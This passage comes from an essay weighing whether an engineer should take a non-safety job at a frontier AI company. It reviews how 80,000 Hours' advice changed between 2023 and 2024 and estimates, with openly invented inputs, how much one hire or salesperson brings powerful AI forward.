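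A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Remmelt's post argued that refusing achieves nothing, because someone less skilled and less worried will take the job and the safety-washing will continue only "marginally less effectively". For that reason, the commenter thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking. Remmelt answered a similar point by arguing that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, many people would learn at once that the work is harmful. Expert 3 also thought that conscientious people could change the culture by refusing together, and that each one who takes a capabilities job weakens the effect. But the engineer can only withhold her own endorsement, which has little effect unless others do the same.

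Her colleagues may also take her presence as evidence of what she believes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that a worried employee could change some minds at an AI company, because nobody really knows how dangerous AI is and opinions may shift as evidence comes in. Mowshowitz answered that he wouldn't believe a co-worker who spent every day trying to create AGI while claiming that the job was horribly bad, because nobody who really thought so would do it. Wiblin remained more optimistic about persuasion from inside, but he was sceptical too, since people rarely dare to argue for a minority view at work. His point about uncertainty helps someone who thinks the work may be dangerous and says so, but it helps much less if she thinks the work is wrong, since her colleagues can see that she does it anyway.

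## How 80,000 Hours and other advisers changed their guidance

80,000 Hours takes its name from the length of a typical working life, about 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. It grew out of a talk that Benjamin Todd and some fellow students gave at Oxford. Todd recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Your Biggest Lever* (May 2026) that about 24 people came and about six eventually changed their plans completely. He said in the Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) that the charity had more than 50 staff by July 2026. They gave free one-to-one advice, published articles and a podcast, and ran a job board with about a thousand openings, all of which donations pay for.

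80,000 Hours advises people on whether to take jobs at AI companies and also lists open jobs, so its guidance can reach the same person twice. It says it has led thousands of people to change career path. That figure doesn't show how many of them went to frontier companies, or how many of those took jobs outside safety.

Other advisers also refer people to 80,000 Hours' survey of experts. In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published *Jobs that can help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes. It listed jobs that he wished more people were pursuing, starting with safety research and information security. It also included "Other roles at AI companies", which he described as suitable for generalists but with major pros and cons. He called such a role a debatable path. Some people believed that it did more harm than good, by helping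 companies push ahead with dangerous AI before the risks had received much attention, and he thought this "a pretty reasonable take". He kept the roles on his list anyway and referred readers to the survey for the arguments on each side.

His general advice was to learn a great deal about the risks, to work for an organisation whose leaders one has good reason to trust, or both. He also expected the list to change a lot from year to year. The charity's advice on the same question did change, and most of it now depends on trust in a company's leaders.

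### The review of June 2023

80,000 Hours published its own answer in June 2023, in a career review now titled *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The copy it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum had "non-safety roles" in the title, so the intended audience included people considering capabilities or product jobs. The review's overall recommendation was "it's complicated", and every revision has kept that wording.

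The advice under that heading was fairly encouraging to beginners. 80,000 Hours would have preferred slower progress, all else equal, and thought broadly advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful. But it thought many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could do some good. Its reasons were close to those of Experts 6 and 8 in its survey, and it added that faster progress by careful companies might keep careless ones out of the field. It considered career capital the biggest effect of the job for someone early in their career, because a newcomer probably wouldn't have much impact "whether for good or for bad".

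The charity was less sure about the ethics. It had written elsewhere about whether a person may take a harmful job to do more good, but said it didn't know how capabilities jobs fitted into that framework. A careful AI project might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and in many value systems failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend roles that could harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

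It did warn readers against certain positions, including work that makes training very large models more efficient, unless they "feel awesome" about the company being a force for good. With less confidence, it added marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, because they tend to create hype. The warning would have covered the engineer's pretraining offer, but probably not her offer to work on the coding product, unless she counted building a product as commercialisation.

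Although the advice depended heavily on the company, the charity declined to say which companies deserved such confidence. A reader of the forum copy urged it to be more opinionated, because an engineer considering capabilities work to build skills would need to know where those skills would end up being used. The charity replied that it had no confident view beyond an impression that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took existential risk more seriously than other companies did.

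### The argument over the job board

Critics of 80,000 Hours objected more to its job board than to its article, because the job adverts lacked the article's caveats. In February 2024 Remmelt quoted some of the product jobs the board had listed. One employer wanted someone to prototype products quickly and learn how generative models could solve users' problems. Another wanted a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" to document good practice on tasks that mattered to customers. Remmelt asked how the charity weighed any safety benefit from such hires against sending top engineers to help OpenAI and Anthropic scale their technology.

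Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 review, defended the listing of non-safety roles that month. The review had already argued that a junior product job could build career capital while doing little harm, which supported listing such roles. Remmelt's question about skill points to a weakness in that argument. An engineer who gets hired with the help of the charity's advice is likely to be a strong candidate, and the review's reassurance about small effects applies best to weaker candidates.

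In July 2024 a forum writer called on the charity and similar organisations to remove OpenAI from their job boards entirely. The writer accepted that the community should keep some relationship with OpenAI, but thought it should not give the company free resources or treat it as an organisation in good standing on safety. Some individuals might do useful work there, but the writer thought this took great skill and a lot of background knowledge, so a job board that gives applicants little context was a bad way to send people. The writer disagreed with the charity's long review and found it out of date, but did not object to the charity publishing it.

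The distinction is fair, because people who read the review see the objections before applying, while people who scan a list of engineering vacancies may never see them. The charity could also easily address this without delisting OpenAI, by keeping only the jobs that need the least explaining. The job board's manager replied that it now listed only security jobs and direct safety work at OpenAI.

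80,000 Hours replied by removing OpenAI's ordinary capabilities and product jobs from its job board, but it kept the company on the board. Forum users still disagreed about whether that was enough. One thought a person could do a tremendous amount of good or harm at OpenAI, and wanted AI companies on the board to make the good more likely. Another thought it deeply unethical to advertise jobs building superintelligence at all. The narrower listing fits the first user's argument better than the old listing did, because a reader is far more likely to do good in a safety job than in sales. 80,000 Hours still ends its review with a link to openings at frontier companies for readers who have considered the arguments and want to go ahead.

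### "Steering clear"

The review changed later than the board did. The May 2024 copy of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* has almost the same text as the June 2023 copy, except that "company" has replaced "lab". It still gives Hilton's advice on non-safety roles.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) announced 80,000 Hours' new version of the review on 30 August. The charity had decided to revise the review in May because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working for frontier companies. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should work for them. The forum writer didn't call the review out of date until July, so that complaint can't have prompted the decision.

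Koehler's announcement didn't name the events, but the new text lists concerns about OpenAI that probably cover most of them. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024 several senior people left its Superalignment team, citing a lack of support. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never gave it access. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The charity also mentioned the agreements that had stopped departing staff from criticising the company.

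The comparison below covers the passages on non-safety roles.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs to avoid unless the reader trusts the company | Making the training of very large models more efficient; marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | All work on more powerful models; business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales, operations |
| Effect of these jobs | Commercial roles "somewhat likely to be harmful" | For "the vast majority of jobs", mainly to help the company succeed and speed up AI |
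| Junior capabilities roles | Many harmless, some possibly beneficial | No such reassurance |
| Shaping the company from inside | One of three advantages of the job | A bonus, and "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join |
| Pay | Absent from the pros and cons | An advantage, and a threat to clear thinking about risk |

80,000 Hours changed its default advice but kept nearly the same exception. In 2023, a reader could take one of the doubtful jobs if she felt awesome about the company being a force for good. In 2024, 80,000 Hours recommended "steering clear" unless she trusted the company's leadership and structures enough to feel that way. The charity had previously warned about only a few kinds of work, so a recruiter or a product engineer could assume that the job was acceptable. Under the 2024 advice she should assume that it isn't, and both of the engineer's offers fall under the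 warning.

The charity attaches the trust condition to these jobs because work such as sales helps only if the company's success is itself a good thing. A safety researcher or a security engineer works on a particular risk and may reduce it even if the company as a whole makes the world more dangerous. The charity guessed that securing powerful systems was beneficial no matter how irresponsible the company was, but that working in its communications department "very much isn't". It allowed that some jobs in between could help, such as an operations role that improves a safety team's coordination with the rest of the company.

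It also had the impression that technical work on building larger models with more data and computing power did the most to bring transformative AI closer, and that work done after training, such as fine-tuning and applications, did less. By this reasoning, the engineer would do less direct harm on the coding product than in pretraining, although the recommendation is to avoid both.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours had written nothing about replaceability, the argument that taking a job makes little difference because someone else would do it anyway. In 2024 it called the argument not "that strong". It reasoned that an offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the company is short of good people, so more talent means more work gets done. It added that someone who believes the work is harmful has a strong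 common-sense moral reason not to do it, even if it would get done anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection.

The review's closest advice on the engineer's question is in a footnote on career capital, which considers whether someone may take a slightly harmful job for a while if it lets her do more good later. 80,000 Hours quoted the expert who had estimated one extra person's contribution at one part in 6,000, and it saw some merit in the argument for taking such a job. But it was wary because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical actions, and it generally recommended trying hard to build the skills elsewhere. It did not say that the plan is never right. This is a real retreat from its position in 2023, when its guess was that it should sometimes recommend such roles.

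The new version also gave a reason why the career capital may be worth less than it looks. Governments and independent evaluators value independence, and they may be concerned about an applicant's history at a frontier company, especially if she still has a financial stake in it. An engineer who takes the pretraining job to qualify for a post at an evaluation organisation will probably be paid partly in shares, so she could gain a conflict of interest along with the skills.

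For people who turn the offer down, the charity listed alternatives, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks, nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, and university groups. Someone whom a dozen safety teams have rejected has probably applied to some of these already, so two of the charity's more modest suggestions are more useful to her. One is to learn machine learning at a company that builds AI products, for instance in medicine, without pushing towards transformative AI. The other is to work as a software engineer at a large technology firm.

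### Advice for a shorter timetable

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI, having previously advised on many causes. As a result, more of its readers will probably look for safety jobs, fail to get one, and have to decide what to do next.

The review has had only small edits since August 2024. In it, 80,000 Hours still lists the leading companies as of summer 2024 and says companies could plausibly build powerful general AI "in the next few decades". Todd now plans around a shorter timeline. In his shortest scenario, companies automate AI research one to four years from now, and in a slower one, this happens in the early 2030s. He rewrote the charity's career guide as a book, also called *80,000 Hours*, which was published in May 2026. He is still the charity's president but says he has no ongoing responsibilities there, so his interviews about the book reflect his own views and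 don't replace the review.

Todd gave The Cognitive Revolution a rule of thumb for building career capital on shorter timelines. A year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost time after roughly four or five years, so it is worth doing even for someone who expects to have only five years in which to help. A two-year capabilities job is harder to justify this way. If someone who could start safety work today spent two of her five years on it, the job would have to make her about two-thirds more productive for the remaining three years to match five years of safety work. Someone without a safety offer gives up much less, so her choice depends on whether the frontier company would teach her more than her other options would.

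Todd gave his own list of those options on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. He recommended that newcomers start with a few months of intensive effort: taking a crash course in the field (he mentioned those run by BlueDot, a training organisation), asking people at organisations they like what would make a strong candidate, applying for every suitable job and fellowship, and building a portfolio project in any spare time. If they get no offers, he suggested they ask themselves what they can do in the next one or two years to learn a skill that will help, and gave a startup, government or a different cause as examples. He didn't mention frontier companies among these examples, but he didn't rule them out, since he said that people could learn these skills in any field that teaches them. He also suggested contributing without changing jobs, through donations, public communication or politics.

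Asked about frontier companies on The Cognitive Revolution, Todd again said it was complicated. The host, Nathan Labenz, had asked about someone who could make the same sort of contribution inside or outside a company, so Todd mostly discussed safety research. He thought the companies were among the best places for it, partly because someone has to get a new method into the product, but he also pointed to good work done elsewhere. He thought much of the disagreement came from how likely people consider catastrophe. Those who think it very likely, and alignment research hopeless, see an indefinite pause as the only option, while those who think AI is coming anyway and humanity will probably get through are much keener on working at the companies.

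He said less about jobs outside safety, but he was slightly more permissive than the review. He wouldn't entirely rule out joining a more safety-conscious company to help it win. But like Mowshowitz, he found that conclusion suspiciously convenient given the pay and prestige, so he wanted people to have a concrete strategy for the job, including a reason they had to carry it out there.

That is a demanding standard for a fallback job. The engineer could still meet it if she could name a skill she could learn only by working on large-scale training, the teams that want that skill, and a date for leaving. It wouldn't be enough to say that she would learn a lot and might transfer.

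He also thought that most people can't keep working for a company whose mission they reject, and that they tend to leave after a couple of years. His example was OpenAI, where he believed almost all the especially safety-minded staff had left. He therefore thought most people should choose an employer they agree with. He thought the rare person who can work at a company they strongly disagree with should consider it, because he was also scared of a world in which no one who worries about safety works at any leading company.

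80,000 Hours has also begun to address people who have already joined. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* tells staff of frontier companies, and those who expect to join one soon, that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples of roles include engineering and operations. It also gives three examples from OpenAI. Employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario.

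The cases are poor evidence for taking a fallback job. Leung and Kokotajlo worked on governance and policy, and the charity admires both for what they did after leaving. The employees who spoke up are closer to the engineer's situation, although the charity doesn't say what their jobs were. The page is consistent with the review, because someone can think a person should have turned down a job and still want her to use the position well once she has it. But a reader could easily take praise for insiders as encouragement to become one.

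### Precautions for people who join

The precautions have changed less than the advice on whether to join. In both versions of its review, 80,000 Hours told people to stay in touch with the wider safety community so that their opinions don't drift with those of their colleagues. It suggested that researchers and engineers could spend some of their working time with a safety-focused group. In 2024 it put the advice about outside contact more sharply, telling readers not to end up in a position where everyone they talk to earns a living from the company's success.

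Money is the second concern. In 2023 80,000 Hours suggested that people in any career save at least 6 to 12 months' expenses. It also thought people who couldn't afford to leave, or were unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure, probably shouldn't work at these companies. In the newer text, 80,000 Hours gives no savings figure but advises employees to keep some of their money outside the company. The 2023 heading "Be ready to switch" became "Be ready to quit".

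The charity also asked employees to watch how their own jobs change, and to act if a role stops having the effect they wanted. It had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles during the application process. The engineer might apply to a safety team, hear from the recruiter that pretraining has an opening, and have only days to decide on a fallback offer she hadn't sought. The charity's advice to discuss any such role in advance with people outside the company is most useful in that situation.

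On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd added advice meant to catch slow changes in a person's standards. He recommended having close friends who are willing to confront her, since most friends would rather keep things pleasant, and giving them a written commitment about what she will do if a certain thing happens. He also suggested judging a company by specific decisions, such as whether it kept a commitment when that was hard, and by what people who know its leaders well think of their character.

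Precautions such as having candid friends and a year's savings protect an engineer's judgement and her freedom to leave, but until she quits, she speeds up AI as much as she would without them. These precautions are a reason to think that a justified job will stay justified, but they can't justify taking the job.

### Karnofsky and the charity's main funder

Karnofsky seems to have moved in the opposite direction from the charity. In 2023 he thought it was reasonable to believe that non-safety jobs do more harm than good. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the charity's podcast, he had joined Anthropic and was arguing that a company must stay competitive to reduce some risks. The two views are compatible, because the earlier one was about AI companies in general and left room for trusted ones. But his 2025 argument gives capabilities staff at Anthropic a much stronger defence than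 his 2023 list did.

Karnofsky's career also connects the charity to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, which he co-founded, is the charity's largest funder. In a footnote to its current review, 80,000 Hours discloses this, his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and her shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The May 2024 version of the footnote mentioned only the funding. Karnofsky had disclosed the marriage and the shares a year earlier in his Cold Takes list. The current footnote leaves out his job at Anthropic. The charity attached it to a link to one of his articles, some way from the passage that compares companies. In that passage, the charity lists its concerns about OpenAI, notes that Meta has no comparable safety commitments, and reports that the site AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic the highest overall score.

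A bias towards Anthropic would most likely show in the exception for trusted companies. The public events at OpenAI are enough to explain why the charity singled it out, so the passage isn't evidence of bias, but a reader who wants to rely on the exception should assess Anthropic herself. The warning against most jobs is easier to trust, because it applies to Anthropic too and became stricter while the tie existed. The funder has also supported two of the alternative employers the charity now recommends, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which Karnofsky's 2023 list named as Open Philanthropy grantees.

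## How much one extra employee speeds up AI development

Nearly every defence of taking a fallback job assumes that one more employee hardly changes when powerful AI arrives. Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey estimated the effect by noting that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase that number by 1/6,000.

The 1/6,000 estimate leaves out several factors that partly cancel. Most NeurIPS authors don't build the largest models, so an engineer at a frontier company does a larger share of the work in a much smaller group. The estimate also counts everyone equally, whereas Expert 9 thought that top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". Both omissions make the estimate too low. Expert 8 also assumed, in effect, that nobody else would take the job and that progress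 grows in proportion to the number of researchers, although researchers also need chips. These assumptions make the estimate too high. The figure is also only a share, so it doesn't measure how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of her.

### Turning a share into hours

Let an ordinary employee's productivity be 1 and the new hire's be q. If she declines, there is a chance r that the company fills the post anyway, with someone whose productivity is q₂. By accepting, she adds this much labour to the company:

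q − r·q₂

Dividing by N, the number of research and engineering staff, gives the proportional increase in the company's labour. Multiplying by ε, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research labour grows by 1%, gives the increase in the speed of progress, which is smaller. Multiplying that by the time left until powerful AI would otherwise arrive gives the time saved, because a company that works 1% faster finishes two years' work about a week sooner. If she would leave before powerful AI arrives, it is better to use the time she stays.

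Suppose the engineer is slightly better than the next candidate (q is 1.1 and q₂ is 1), the company has 2,000 such staff, ε is 0.4, and powerful AI is two years away. If there is a 0.8 chance that the company would fill the post without her, she adds 0.3 of an ordinary employee and speeds up progress by 0.006%. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so powerful AI arrives about one hour sooner.

| Assumption | Net labour added | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
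|---|---|---|
| The post would stay empty (r = 0) | 1.1 | About 4 hours |
| The company would probably fill it (r = 0.8) | 0.3 | About 1 hour |
| The company would certainly fill it (r = 1) | 0.1 | About 20 minutes |
| She is worth ten ordinary employees (q = 10, r = 0.8) | 9.2 | About 32 hours |

Over two years, Expert 8's 1/6,000 comes to about three hours, which is within the range for an ordinary hire.

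All the inputs are assumptions, but there is some evidence for ε. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate it from a company's budget. A company that wants the most research for its money shifts spending between people and chips until an extra dollar on either buys the same amount of research. If a third of the budget then goes to researchers, 1% more of them costs a third of 1% of the budget and yields about a third of 1% more research. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, so an ε of 0.4 is slightly high. If companies misjudge what their researchers are worth, the share only reflects what the companies believe.

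Even an ε of a third may overstate the engineer's effect on the date. Research makes algorithms more efficient, but models also improve because companies train them on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year while the computing power used in training grows four- or fivefold, so algorithms account for roughly two fifths of the combined growth. If the engineer affects only that part, ε falls to about 0.14 and her effect on the date falls from an hour to about 20 minutes.

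Researchers also compete for chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time it takes to run experiments would limit a speed-up. A new colleague who brings no chips has to share the existing ones, which makes her less useful unless her job is to reduce the computing power that experiments need.

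The company will probably grow too. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If that continued, 2,000 staff would become at least 8,000 in two years, and the engineer's average share over the period would be about half what the formula gives.

The effect could be much larger mainly because some people have unusually good ideas. Expert 11 imagined an insight that brings artificial general intelligence six months closer. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having such an insight and sharing it with the company would bring the date forward by more than four hours on average. That is as much as all of an employee's ordinary work would bring it forward if the post would otherwise stay empty. Few engineers have a chance that high, but the first three rows of the table don't apply to someone with a record of important results.

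### Whether someone else would do the work

The reasons 80,000 Hours gave for rejecting the replaceability argument fit the formula well. Winning an offer suggests that q is above q₂, and a shortage of good candidates lowers r. The charity also thought replaceability was "usually too hard to model" to be an important factor.

That goes a little too far, because the result differs elevenfold between a post that would stay empty and one that would certainly be filled. The engineer can learn something about r by asking how long the post has been open and whether the team has a fixed number of places or hires everyone who passes its interviews. If it hires everyone who passes, she isn't taking anyone's place and r is close to 0. But the charity is right that r matters little if she only needs to know whether she is adding minutes, hours or months, because an ordinary hire adds minutes or hours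 whatever r is.

The formula also leaves out what the other candidate does instead. Suppose she takes the pretraining job and he joins a rival frontier company. Her employer has gained only 0.3 of an employee on average, but the industry may have gained nearly all of her work, because he is still working on frontier models. Someone who cares about when any company builds powerful AI should therefore use a lower r than someone who cares about a single company. 80,000 Hours noted that progress at one company could also speed up its rivals through racing or leaks, but that companies compete for a limited supply of chips, talent and investment, so some of one company's gain may come at its rivals' expense.

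If she is worse at the job than the person she displaces, she slows the company down on net. That can happen because interviews are imperfect, but she can hardly plan on it.

### An hour for everyone

If taking a job makes powerful AI arrive an hour sooner, everyone alive has an hour less to prepare for it. Suppose that one more year of preparation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Losing an hour would then increase that chance by a little over one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 9,000 deaths on average.

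The one percentage point is invented, and people disagree about it far more than about staff numbers. Those who think alignment is very hard but solvable would choose a larger number, while those who think an extra year would mostly be wasted would choose one close to zero. Expert 8 was nearer the second group, and wrote that shortening timelines now doesn't sacrifice "that much safety" compared with being in a better position closer to the critical period. That belief supports Expert 8's conclusion at least as much as the 1/6,000 does. A reader who rejects the belief can accept the 1/6,000 and still think the job does serious harm.

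If the engineer's harm is multiplied by 8 billion, the benefit of her later safety work should be too, however small one researcher's effect may be. On these numbers, the job is worth taking if she eventually reduces the chance of catastrophe by two in a million, a change too small to detect. How many years of safety work that would take depends on how much a safety researcher achieves and on whether she ever becomes one. Any good that powerful AI does, such as curing diseases, would also arrive an hour sooner for everyone.

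The argument that one hire hardly matters is weaker than its defenders want. Someone who thinks speeding up AI development by an hour is too little to care about should also dismiss most of the good she hoped to do inside the company, because it is probably about as small.

### Pretraining or the coding product

The formula treats all research and engineering jobs alike, but in the 2024 version of its review, 80,000 Hours argued that work after pretraining speeds up AI less. This was because it expected the next generation of models to improve mainly through greater scale, better data and better algorithms.

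The charity published this advice at the end of August 2024, and the facts soon began to change. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), researchers developed new methods around September 2024 for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies had typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for the training that followed. With the new methods, tripling the computing power for the later training helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining.

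Epoch AI illustrated the saving with rough figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. The new methods could reach the same performance with about $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding. Development was still expensive because of the experiments behind such methods. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing power for research at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

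Product competition helped push OpenAI in this direction. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster". Epoch AI also thought OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 while rivals were taking its customers.

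The charity's distinction therefore failed its next major test. But pretraining may still matter. Epoch AI thought the shift would be temporary, because a company can cheaply triple part of its budget only while that part is small. In September 2025 it expected the fast growth in later training to last not much more than another year, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more computing power than GPT-4.5.

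Whether the work removes a current bottleneck for the next model is a better guide than the stage of training. In 2025 the bottlenecks included good data for later training and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. An engineer on the coding product who turned customers' programming problems into such environments would be doing frontier work, unlike one who designed its billing page. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey also suggested checking whether others can build on the work. Improvements that suit only today's hardware or models, or that duplicate what others are doing anyway, do less to bring powerful AI closer.

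AI researchers use the coding product, unlike most other products, so improving it can also speed up their work. If the engineer's improvements make 2,000 colleagues 0.1% more productive, she adds as much labour as two ordinary hires, several times what the formula gives for an ordinary research job. Researchers at rival companies may use the product too. So the coding job may well speed up AI more than the pretraining job, the opposite of what the 2024 advice implies.

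### When models write most of the code

Models now do much of the work that companies used to hire engineers for. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

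Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. It also polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what the number meant. On one strict reading, Anthropic would be as happy with its current tools as with having every technical employee work four times as many hours without them. A gain that large would radically change the writer's forecasts.

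METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated how much researchers' total output could rise if they produced eight times as much code (METR 2026). If code can't replace the other parts of research, researchers soon have more code than they can use and spend their time on those other parts. In that case, code output would rise eightfold only if coding had become at least 23 times faster, and total output would rise 2.75-fold.

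None of these multipliers enters the formula directly. If AI tools make everybody four times as productive, the engineer's share of the company's labour stays the same. The tools change her contribution only if they make human labour more or less important to progress, or help some people more than others.

AI models that help with research could either reduce or increase how much an extra employee speeds up development. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company can get more research done by running more copies of a model, a growing part of its budget goes to chips instead of people, and an extra hire speeds up development less. But Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas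 than they can pursue. If progress is limited by a shortage of people who can check results and choose what to try next, each of those people matters more than before.

Anthropic describes new employees as carrying out tasks that someone else has specified and senior ones as deciding which problems are worth solving. Claude is strongest at the first kind of work, so a junior engineer has less effect on how fast AI develops, and slightly less reason to feel guilty about taking the job. If she mainly writes code, she may add less than q = 1.1 implies, since somebody has to review what she and her agents produce. An experienced researcher with good judgement may add several times more.

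Human researchers may not keep their advantage in judgement for long. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the human suggested the better next step. The judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other sessions, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

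The formula leaves out the fact that better models help build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if research had become four times as productive between those two models, which the researchers thought was very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only 9% per point.

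Since 9% is three fifths of the threshold, each improvement would lead to another three fifths as large, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original improvement. Given enough time, an hour of the engineer's work could therefore be worth about two and a half hours. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising. Above the threshold, the effect of an early improvement has no such limit in the model, so the claim that one hire hardly matters would need a different argument.

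### How sales pay for training

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys more chips and data for training, and the training makes the models better still. They think this is already happening inside AI companies, even though AI's effect on the whole economy remains small.

The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough estimate of one salesperson's effect. Suppose she brings in $5 million a year that the company wouldn't otherwise have earned, and the company spends half of it on chips for research. That would increase OpenAI's projected $9 billion of such spending in 2025 by one part in 3,600. If labour accounts for 40% of progress and computing power for 60%, two years of these sales would bring powerful AI about three hours closer. An engineer whose post would otherwise stay empty has about the same effect. The sales figure is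 invented, and the salesperson's effect would be smaller at a company with a larger budget, as the engineer's would be at one with a larger staff. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that only technical staff accelerate AI.

Sales probably do less to pay for chips directly than to attract investment that pays for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending mostly from outside investment, which depends on what investors expect. A large new contract may therefore be worth more as evidence that customers will pay than as cash. This helps explain why Expert 1 was more worried about fundraising and publicity than about junior research. But if the customer would otherwise have bought from a rival, the sale mostly moves money from one frontier company to another.

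80,000 Hours warned in 2024 that work after pretraining makes products better, which attracts investment and so pays for faster fundamental progress. Anyone who chooses to work on the coding product because it seems less harmful should give that warning as much weight as the advice it qualified.

### Slower now, faster later

Expert 6 and Mowshowitz both gave some weight to the possibility that slowing AI down now would lead to a sudden jump later. In 80,000 Hours' version of this idea, known as a hardware overhang, the world's stock of chips keeps growing even if research slows. When researchers learn how to build transformative AI, companies can use the accumulated chips all at once, and models improve very quickly. Society would then have less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, which is when safety research may be most useful.

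Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Epoch AI found that training runs grew more slowly than expected while companies kept building data centres, so each run used a smaller share of the available computing power. It warned that growth in training runs could "come back with a vengeance". If so, the engineer's hour isn't a pure loss, because using some of those chips now leaves less room for a jump later. An hour with nearly dangerous systems might also be more useful to safety researchers than an hour today.

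But Mowshowitz replies that better models attract investment in chips, which implies that fewer chips would accumulate if progress were slower. Local opposition also limits data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI has used a similar argument about chips accumulating to defend developing and releasing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours thought Sam Altman's large chip ventures cast doubt on his sincerity, though not on the general argument.

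An overhang would justify some jobs more than others. It would partly justify improving algorithms or fine-tuning models, because that work uses chips that already exist. It would not justify arranging the financing for a new data centre, and would do little to justify a sales job whose contracts help pay for one.

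## Whether the job leads to safety work later

An engineer who accepts that her job will bring powerful AI slightly closer needs it to lead to some greater good later. Defenders of such jobs hope that she will learn skills safety employers want, or move onto a safety team at the same company. These possibilities justify the job only if it makes safety work more likely than her other options would, because she could also build skills elsewhere and reapply.

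### What safety employers can't find

On The Cognitive Revolution in early 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS sorted technical safety researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical worries about AI into new lines of experiment. Iterators run and refine experiments, and they fill most of the field's jobs. Amplifiers manage people and projects so that research teams can grow. Kidd said hardly anyone hires connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organisations. Groups of about 10 to 30 people want amplifiers most, and he expected the rest of the field to follow within a year or two as AI tools take over more of the technical work.

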